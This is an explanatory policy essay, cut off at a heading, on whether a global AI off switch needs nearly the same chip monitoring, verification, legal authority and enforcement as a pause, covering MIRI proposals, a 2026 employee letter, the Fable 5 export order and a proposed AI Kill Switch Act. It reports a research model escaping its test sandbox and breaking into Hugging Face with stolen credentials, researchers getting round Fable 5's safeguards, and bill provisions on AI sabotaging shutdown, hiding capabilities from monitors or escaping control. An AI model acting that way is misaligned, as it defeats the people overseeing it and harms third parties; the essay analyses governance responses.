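# Does a credible AI off switch need nearly the full machinery of a pause?

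## What is an AI off switch, and how does it differ from a pause?

An AI off switch is a standing ability to stop the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) if governments decide it should stop. A pause is an actual halt in that development. A group of states could build an off switch and never use it.

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop frontier AI, and the leading ones believe they could soon automate much of AI research. Some researchers fear that systems improved in this way would escape human control. Others worry more about AI-assisted weapons, or about a contest between the United States and China. Few governments want to stop AI development today, so an off switch appeals to people who want a middle position, because preparing to be able to stop looks like a much smaller request.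 The argument against this position is that a working switch needs chip monitoring, verification between states, legal authority and enforcement, all arranged beforehand, so building one involves most of the political difficulty of a pause.

### Three things people mean by stopping AI

The easiest kind of shutdown is taking one deployed model out of service. The model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer has a kill switch: it can throttle or withdraw the model without asking anyone. Companies used this power twice in the summer of 2026, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an unreleased research model that had taken part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging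 Face. The kill switch fails if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or a thief copies them, because nobody can then recall every copy.

Stopping one company's training run is a little harder. The run occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and the company's managers can order it to end. A government with the right legal power could give the same order and would know where to send it. When AI company staff asked for tools to slow the field, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They could, but their rivals would keep training, and the same systems would probably arrive a little later under different owners.

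Stopping frontier AI development worldwide requires every capable developer in every country to stop, stay stopped, and have some reason to believe that the others have stopped too. That takes the parts of a pause regime: an agreed list of forbidden activities, knowledge of where the chips are, a way to check what their owners do with them, and a response to cheating. People well outside the campaign for a halt also see the international part as the hard one. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. The claim that an off switch needs nearly the full machinery of a pause applies to this worldwide case. A company can switch off a model without a treaty, and a government can stop a domestic training run without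 inspecting other countries' data centres.

### The off switch and the halt

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, used "off switch" to mean a national registry of AI models in *Building an Off Switch for AI*, a talk she gave soon after OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023. AI safety researchers had already spent years on how to turn off a single machine, and she pointed to a 2017 paper that answered people who thought they could always just unplug it. Under her proposal, developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, known capabilities and test results to a government agency, and legislators would make it illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model. The agency could then cut a model off from customers and banks by removing it from the register. Hadfield's switch works through money, because investors would stop paying for the next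 model if it had no market. It would do much less against a laboratory that a state funds for its own purposes.

The larger, global meaning comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that advocates a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 paper by Barnett and Scher of MIRI's governance team, defines an off switch as the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" needed to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide when a legitimate authority decides to. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. Using the switch brings about a halt, which the paper defines as a coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment for as long as safety requires.

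Barnett and Scher divide a halt into stages. An emergency may come first, with a rushed effort to contain a particular system. A short-term pause of months to years follows, and then a long-term moratorium that could last decades. They think the United States could pause alone for a while if American companies had a large enough lead, and use the time to negotiate; with a small lead or none, it would have to involve China from the start. They also allow for partial versions of the switch, including a purely American one as a minimum version.

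Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt because they think the present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, but argue that humanity should at least preserve the option by building an off switch. Building it, they say, commits nobody to using it and requires no agreement about how large the risks are. The capacity to monitor, evaluate and restrict frontier development would also help governments against terrorism, the spread of dangerous capabilities and geopolitical instability, so people who think fears of runaway AI are overblown still have reasons to want it. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the agenda adds that work should begin soon because the infrastructure could take years to build.

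Barnett and Scher call it "uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop. That would probably be true if the ability had no drawbacks, but it does, and they supply much of the evidence themselves. They expect AI to need more intrusive monitoring than other dangerous technologies have needed, because the same chips have many harmless uses. They accept some risk that a government could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends, and rate the danger of bad political lock-in under their preferred scenario as middling. Someone sceptical of extinction risk has to weigh these drawbacks against a benefit they think unlikely. Terrorism and proliferation give sceptics another reason to support a switch, but may justify only a weaker system than a worldwide halt would need.

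Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told Canadian members of parliament on 26 November 2025 that "building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development" (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025). He described the switch as a capability to impose strenuous restrictions if the political will appears. Building the switch is different from using it, and even using it would not stop all AI. Bourgon wanted to keep self-driving cars, present-day chatbots and AI-powered drug discovery, and to stop only the race towards systems that exceed humans in every way. But he also told the committee that the world needs the ability to make agreements to stop pushing the frontier "and to verify and enforce those agreements". By MIRI's own account, then, the switch includes verification and enforcement, which are what the political argument is mostly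 about.

### Why the proposals centre on compute

Almost every proposal for a worldwide off switch works through compute, or processing power. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of a neural network's calculations at once; other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation of this kind, such as a multiplication or addition, and engineers measure a training run by the total FLOP it takes. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, such as a duty to notify a government of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A data centre is a building or campus that houses computer chips, tens of thousands of them in the largest cases, with the power, cooling and fast cabling they need to work together.

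Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished one. The two differ hugely in scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP for every parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and every token (a word or fragment of one) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data would then need about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in sustained training. At the sustained rate, one chip would need about 7,000 years, while 30,000 chips would need about three months if they could exchange results quickly enough to act as one machine.

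Inference requires about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes roughly 10^15 FLOP, or one second on a single H100 at full speed. Memory is the tighter limit. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 500 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so a single server with eight H100s can run it. A company with millions of users still needs many chips, but it can spread them across many sites, and someone with a stolen copy needs only one server.

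An off switch can reach large clusters of chips more easily than small ones, because thirty thousand chips in one place are much harder to hide than eight. Drawing on 2024 work by Girish Sastry and colleagues, Barnett and Scher give four reasons for controlling AI through chips: large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, officials can count them, and few firms can make them. Research ideas and data have none of these properties. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Canadian parliamentarians that the chip supply chain is essentially one manufacturer, using machines from one company and designs from a handful. He also used "off-switch" more narrowly than MIRI does, to mean a chip feature that would let someone disable the chip remotely, as an owner can disable a stolen phone.

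Barnett and Scher do not claim that controlling compute will always work. Better algorithms could reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, developers could spread training over many sites, and more countries could learn to make the chips. A threshold aimed at giant training runs would also miss the danger if a modest amount of further training could make a harmless model harmful, or if a finished model became more dangerous by running for longer on each problem. Regulators would then have to watch much smaller clusters, and the switch would affect many more businesses.

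### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The middle position gained its most prominent supporters on 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI may soon accelerate its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, that society may then need more time, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

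The signatories' seniority matters more than their number. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of its co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The Next Web counted 1,134 names on the first day, and the developer Simon Willison later put the figure at 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. It put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

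OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic welcomed agreement on tools to control the pace of frontier AI development, "including the ability to slow it". Neither company committed to slowing down. Similarly, the signatories had asked for the means to slow down but left open whether anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

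Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress, but thought it understated the danger by opening with AI's benefits and using the word "pacing". He would have preferred the signatories to write that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

The careful wording drew signatories with very different ideas of what they were asking for, since they could support an ability without agreeing on what it would include or require. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the capacity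 for "credible, verifiable international coordination" and added that the world may never need to use it. Wolfe's version is close to MIRI's off switch, and Achiam might well object to it.

Barnett and Scher also left open, as a research question, which components of an off switch governments must develop well in advance and which they could put in place at short notice. The dispute over the middle position depends on the answer, because it concerns how much of what a pause needs governments must build and pay for before anyone has decided to pause, if they want to be able to stop frontier AI everywhere.

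## Why would an off switch need the same machinery as a pause?

The argument that an off switch costs nearly as much, politically, as a pause has five steps:

1. A switch is credible only if it would work when governments used it and rival states believe that it would.
2. To work, it must let governments find the AI chips, see what the chips are running, order a stop, check that everyone has stopped, and punish anyone who has not.
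3. A pause regime has to do the same five things.
4. Building the means to do them would take longer than any warning of danger is likely to last.
5. Governments must therefore build them beforehand, and building them would provoke the opposition that a pause would.

The last step is the weakest, because it doesn't separate the burden of having the machinery from the burden of using it. The earlier steps mostly hold, but their exceptions affect how much a government would have to build.

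### Who has to believe in the switch?

An off switch has to work when it is needed, and rival states have to believe that it will. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects states to accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. If Washington and Beijing each doubted the other's switch, neither would have much reason to use its own and hold back its companies.

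A purely national off switch could work without this. Barnett also accepts that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that will settle for much lower assurance, such as those relying on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety work. So the argument applies only to a switch that could sustain a worldwide halt for months or years.

### What a halt has to do

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, argues that stopping an AI system is as much a legal and institutional practice as a technical one. It distinguishes the technical conditions that make interruption possible from "interruption authority", meaning who may order a stop, under what conditions, and how others can contest the order. Even if every AI chip could be shut down remotely, someone would still need the legal right to do it.

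In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reach a similar list by starting from a pause and designing a "Compute Pause Button". They argue that it needs technical controls on chips, tracking of chips and legal rules, and that it fails if any of the three is missing. Each of these in turn needs rules, enforcement and verification. Companies will ignore a rule that nobody enforces, enforcement without checks invites secret cheating, and inspectors cannot identify a breach until a rule defines one. The reasoning is sound, but it isn't independent support for MIRI's view, because Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their eleven mechanisms from an earlier MIRI report, and one author works with PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.

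The most detailed inventory is MIRI's own *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which lists 35 interventions in six groups and grades the technological readiness of each. A high grade means no technological hurdle stands in the way. Medium means real-world use would take significant effort, and low means the intervention lacks even a working prototype or nobody has yet defined important parts of it. Counting the grades gives the following totals.

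| Group | Examples | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres, chips that report their own location | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new factories, controlling equipment, shutting factories down | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Compute monitoring | Setting thresholds, monitoring or restricting what chips run | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Non-compute monitoring | Reports on capabilities, outside testing, auditors, whistleblowers, espionage | 4 | 2 | 1 |
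| Limiting proliferation | Securing model weights, limiting open release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | Tracking researchers, banning some lines of research | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 12 | 8 |

Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors gets a high grade, as do periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres. Location checks built into chips get a low grade. In general, methods that rely on people and paperwork are ready, but many that rely on new hardware are not.

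The grades in the table reflect only how soon engineers could have each part working, not how much opposition it would meet. Espionage and tracking the whereabouts of leading AI researchers are both graded as highly ready because a government could do either with the tools it has, but tracking researchers would be among the hardest items on the list to defend in public.

Barnett and colleagues also assess how far five plans for a halt depend on each intervention. They label an intervention "required" if the plan can't work without it, "maybe required" if another method could do the same job or the need depends on how far AI has advanced by then, and "helpful" if it is useful but dispensable. A halt therefore doesn't need all 35 interventions. Every plan needs substantial control over compute, but a government could get that control through chip tracking, data-centre monitoring or limits on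 manufacturing. Most of the plans also need tight security for models and restrictions on open release, and most rely on at least one intervention with a low readiness grade.

These grades are early estimates by people who favour a halt. MIRI's web page for *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes the contents as preliminary thoughts and a starting point for later work. Some grades may already be out of date. Barnett writes in his 2026 paper that mechanisms for telling training from inference need to advance "beyond prototypes and demonstrations" and to withstand attack by states. If working prototypes now exist, some of the low grades should probably rise to medium. But a prototype that a hostile government can defeat would not reassure a rival, so the higher grades would do little to make a worldwide off switch credible.

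### Halts that need less, and halts that need more

In one of the plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. They first deal with the emergency, perhaps by shutting down a data centre where a rogue system is running. Then they set up global monitoring of compute, with strict limits on training, a ban on research that makes AI more efficient, and measures to stop the most capable models from spreading. If the methods for verifying what chips are doing have matured by then, approved work can continue. Otherwise governments may have to turn the chips off altogether.

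Governments could halt AI development without being able to see what the chips are running. They would have to find the chips, cut the power and let foreign inspectors confirm that the machines are off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end everyday use of existing AI. A government with only this crude switch would hesitate to use it, and its rivals would know that. Better monitoring makes a halt less disruptive and so a more believable threat. Governments therefore need to see what chips are running more to make them willing to order a halt than to carry it out.

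A moratorium on making new AI chips, another of the plans from Barnett and colleagues, would need even less machinery. The chips are made in a few dozen advanced factories, and rivals could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that these had closed, without looking inside any data centre. But the chips already sold would keep working. Barnett and colleagues published the plan in July 2025 and cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate the stock would have roughly quadrupled by October 2026, and a ban on production would leave all of it in use.

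The five functions are too few in other respects. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, so a durable halt would have to cover all three. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Governments would then have to watch people and ideas as well.

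The machinery in step 2 is enough for an early halt, but it may not be enough once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett points out that nobody can yet prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many versions, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Governments would therefore have to control every cluster able to run the model, including very small ones.

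### Is it really the same machinery?

A comparison with plans for an actual pause supports step 3. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out MIRI's draft treaty, which would halt dangerous advances but keep present AI applications available. Barnett describes a regime based on that treaty. It prohibits training above a compute threshold, moves all large clusters into monitored data centres, tracks chip production, restricts some research, and lets states check on one another. This regime combines the functions of a working off switch with the decision to use it.

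The overlap arises partly because the same few people at MIRI wrote the treaty, the readiness table and the definition of an off switch. But a plan from outside MIRI has much the same parts. Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee AI training and use. Those who control AI systems would have to report how much computation they use, chip makers would have to meet agreed requirements, and countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to advanced hardware.

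Barnett goes further and says that the infrastructure needed to steer or slow AI development is "largely the same" as the infrastructure needed to halt it. To make sure that developers use certain safety techniques, or go slowly with one kind of research, a government still has to know what they are training. If he is right, people who want only to pace AI development cannot avoid the machinery by asking for less than a halt. But if chip monitoring serves several policies, a government that installs it has not thereby chosen a halt, and might never do more than require safety tests.

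An off switch with the same functions as a pause also doesn't have to use them all equally all the time. A law that lets a president order a halt can sit unused for decades, and so can an agreed schedule of sanctions. But a register of chips would soon be wrong if it weren't kept up to date, because chips are sold and moved every day. Monitoring equipment falls in between, because data centres could install it and governments could agree not to read most of the data until a halt began.

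Barnett's recommendations show the difference between preparing for a halt and carrying one out. He wants governments to trace existing stocks of chips, keep chip production in few hands, pay for research into monitoring, make companies report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. He does not include a ban on training or restrictions on research. He says that these steps are not a halt and would impose "relatively small costs today", but he gives no figure, and some of the measures are stricter than that suggests. He would let governments require new chips to prove their location securely in order to function. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would have to rent computing power from large cloud companies, and universities or start-ups that want their own chips might not consider that a small cost.

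Barnett calls his recommendations initial infrastructure, which would make later restraint possible. Governments that stopped there would still have to consolidate the chips, install reliable monitoring and agree on inspections after deciding to halt. This partly built switch would be cheaper than a finished one but would give a rival state much less reason for confidence. Supporters of the middle position can fairly say that preparation is cheap, or that the switch would work at once, but it's hard to see how both could be true of the same measures.

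### How long is the warning?

Step 4 compares the time needed to build the machinery with the time between a clear warning and the last moment when a halt would help. Estimates of the building time are rough. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that a licensing system could be ready within a year. It would stop or slow a chip after a set amount of computation until an authority renewed the chip's licence. A firmware update could add this to chips already in use, though a well-resourced owner could probably defeat it. Limits on how many chips can work together might also take less than a year. Tamper-proof hardware that measures and caps computation would need several years of research, and chips that encrypt models to prevent unauthorised use would need one to five years.

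*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is a useful check on these numbers, most of which originate with MIRI or supporters of a pause. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort, and one way would be to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust. So MIRI and Oxford both expect strong verification to take years. Neither estimate includes the time governments might spend arguing about it first.

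Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much warning governments will get. MIRI says there may be no "warning shot", meaning an accident serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to survive. Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, so governments might learn only afterwards that they had passed one. These are good reasons to prepare early, but they do not show that the warning will be shorter than the building time. If AI systems become dangerous gradually over five years and governments notice in the first year, governments could build a great deal in the time left. If a single training run produces the danger, even a one-year project would be too slow.

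Governments might also pause first and build most of the machinery afterwards. In MIRI's account, a short-term pause would give them time to put in place the measures for a lasting moratorium. They would then need only enough warning for the crude parts, chiefly finding the large data centres and getting the authority to turn them off. This is a strong reply to the claim that everything must exist beforehand, but it depends on governments knowing where the chips are, and Barnett classes losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse. It also assumes that both great powers would keep their chips idle for the years that better verification might take. So step 4 is probably true of chip tracking and new hardware, but weaker for measures that governments could set up during the pause.

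### Standing cost and cost of use

A pause has two kinds of drawbacks. The first kind comes from building and running the machinery, and includes expense, inspections, lost privacy and secrecy, and the risk that somebody abuses it. The second kind comes from halting development, and includes delayed medical advances, lost military advantages, and investments that lose their value. An idle switch has only the first kind. Step 5, the prediction that the switch would provoke the same opposition as the pause, doesn't account for this difference.

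Opponents would still consider the chance that somebody uses the switch. If S is the standing cost, F is the cost of use and p is the probability of use, then a pause costs S + F and a switch has an expected cost of S + pF. Suppose S is 10 and F is 100 for some company. If the company thinks the chance of use is 10 per cent, the switch costs it 20, against 110 for a pause, and it should object much less. If it puts the chance at 80 per cent, the switch costs it 90, and it has almost as much reason to fight the switch as a pause. These numbers are only illustrative, but step 5 requires either that the standing cost make up most of the cost of a pause or that opponents believe the switch will almost certainly be followed by a halt.

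An AI company could reasonably see an off switch as the first step toward a pause. MIRI's April 2026 summary describes its preferred path as building the switch and then "likely" using it for a long-term halt, and recommends starting with the switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible. Opponents may also fear that the machinery will lead to more restrictions. Critics of an AI pause point to American nuclear power, where building plants stayed legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules. If an off switch had strict conditions for its use and supporters who did not want a halt, it would be less likely to lead to one and would probably face less opposition.

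A good switch could also do less damage when used. If governments might one day panic and turn everything off, a company benefits from machinery that would let its existing products keep running. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter shows that some people who do not want a pause still support having the ability to halt AI. But the letter did not specify any inspections, chip features or penalties, so it is weak evidence of how companies would react to a bill that did.

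Some parts of the machinery could provoke nearly as much opposition as a halt just by being in place. A government that refuses to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres would object to them whether or not a halt was in force. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such verification today. Tracking chip sales is different because it would also help to enforce export controls, so people who worry about smuggling could support it without any interest in a pause. Legal authority to order a halt imposes almost no burden until it is used, so people would oppose it mostly because they fear its use. Because the parts differ in this way, defending step 5 requires showing, for each part, who it would burden when no halt is in force and whether they would resist it as hard as they would resist a halt.

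An off switch would be like a fire service. A town pays for its engines and crews every day, but people can still use fire to cook and heat their homes. Likewise, companies could keep training models while an off switch was in place but unused.

The comparison with a fire brigade fails in three ways. Nearly everyone, including the owner, wants a house fire put out, whereas a halt would stop work that its owners want to continue and may think safe. Fire crews also prove themselves on real fires every week, but governments might use an off switch only once, so rivals would have to judge it from inspections and drills. And a town can wait for smoke before sending anyone to look, but a dangerous training run gives outsiders no such sign, so the switch needs some monitoring in ordinary times. Fire-safety rules for buildings are a closer match. They impose costs before any fire breaks out, let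 inspectors onto private property, and are cheaper to follow during construction than afterwards. Property developers complain about the price of sprinklers, but they would fight a ban on building much harder.

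## Can a government order a halt today?

The US government can get a commercial AI model taken offline within hours, as it showed in June 2026, but it has no clear power to stop a company from training the next one, which a halt would require. European regulators have more explicit powers, but these also apply mainly to models on the market.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models already on the market could do the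 same.

According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is that the weakness was narrow and minor. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June.

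Commerce required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, in the United States or abroad, but it did not order Anthropic to shut the models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Americans could have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. They were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

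The controls lasted 18 days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and had promised government evaluators earlier access to its future models.

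The order required no treaty, inspectors or register of chips, because the government knew which company to write to and the company obeyed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). Anyone could check compliance by opening the website and seeing that Fable 5 was gone. Outsiders have no similarly easy way to check whether a company has stopped a training run.

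The order did not cover training. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and its American staff could have continued building a successor. But Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff from the model's weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

The letter also gave the government leverage over other companies. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show models to officials up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part in the scheme. That warning means the scheme is not entirely voluntary, although nobody had yet tested the tools in court.

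### Was the order lawful?

Commerce cited two grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is export regulations that let BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

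Commerce fairly regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment. The letters usually concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but this one covered every foreign national.

The weak point in the government's case is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When a person in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a "release" of technology under the regulations has to reveal the technology itself. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training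 another model on the answers. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover that version.

BIS had taken the opposite position for years. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks export law fits model weights well and arguably covers answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. The letter, however, named the models rather than any dangerous answers.

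No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which made sense for a company that expected to have its product back soon. A company facing a two-year halt would have much more reason to sue, and a court would have time to rule. We can therefore learn from the Fable 5 case how quickly an improvised order can take effect, but very little about how long it would last.

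### Could other American laws reach a training run?

Export law gives the government little power over an American company that trains a model in Texas for its own use. The Commerce Department could perhaps stop foreign employees from handling the weights. That would hurt companies that depend on foreign researchers, but the training run would remain legal.

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, searched American law for powers that could support a system for tracking and licensing frontier models. They considered export regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act particularly promising, but concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

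IEEPA is the basis of most American economic sanctions. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Sanctions on Russia under this law already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, so in that respect IEEPA reaches further than export law. But Congress has barred presidents from using it against "informational materials", which might well include what a model writes. The greater difficulty in halting a training run is that it may involve nothing foreign. A president might point to a company's foreign investors, but using their shareholdings to justify banning a domestic computation would stretch a sanctions law a long way.

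The Defense Production Act was passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Under the definition quoted in the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, its purposes include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and a president who feared a dangerous model could invoke either. Its powers are less suited to ordering a halt. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes a law for mobilising industry, and according to an analysis in Lawfare, Congress designed its main powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories.

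A president could try using the Defense Production Act to put defence work first in the queue for a company's chips, which would push a training run aside. If the chips then sat idle, a judge might reasonably ask what was being produced for the national defence. The act has also recently been used as a threat to get more AI from a company, rather than to halt its work. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic give up limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude.

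President Biden had earlier used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training. Even that drew objections. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that parts of his order exceeded the act's authority. A ban on training would go much further. The act also needs regular renewal, and the extension in force when the Pentagon made its threat ran only through September 2026, so it is an unreliable basis for a halt lasting years.

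### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would replace some of this improvisation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, could attack computer systems. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

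The bill has two main coverage tests. A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At an illustrative $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of the chip's peak speed. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would have to update both definitions by rule every year.

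Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Much of this would cost little, because developers already have kill switches for the models they host.

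The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of four things:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system does something its makers did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
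- a system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody gave it or by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic work. Anadolu Agency reports that officials would get no switch of their own and no direct access to the company's servers.

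A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would obey, but one with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might pay the $20 million to finish something important. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court for an injunction.

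### Would it have covered the cases that prompted it?

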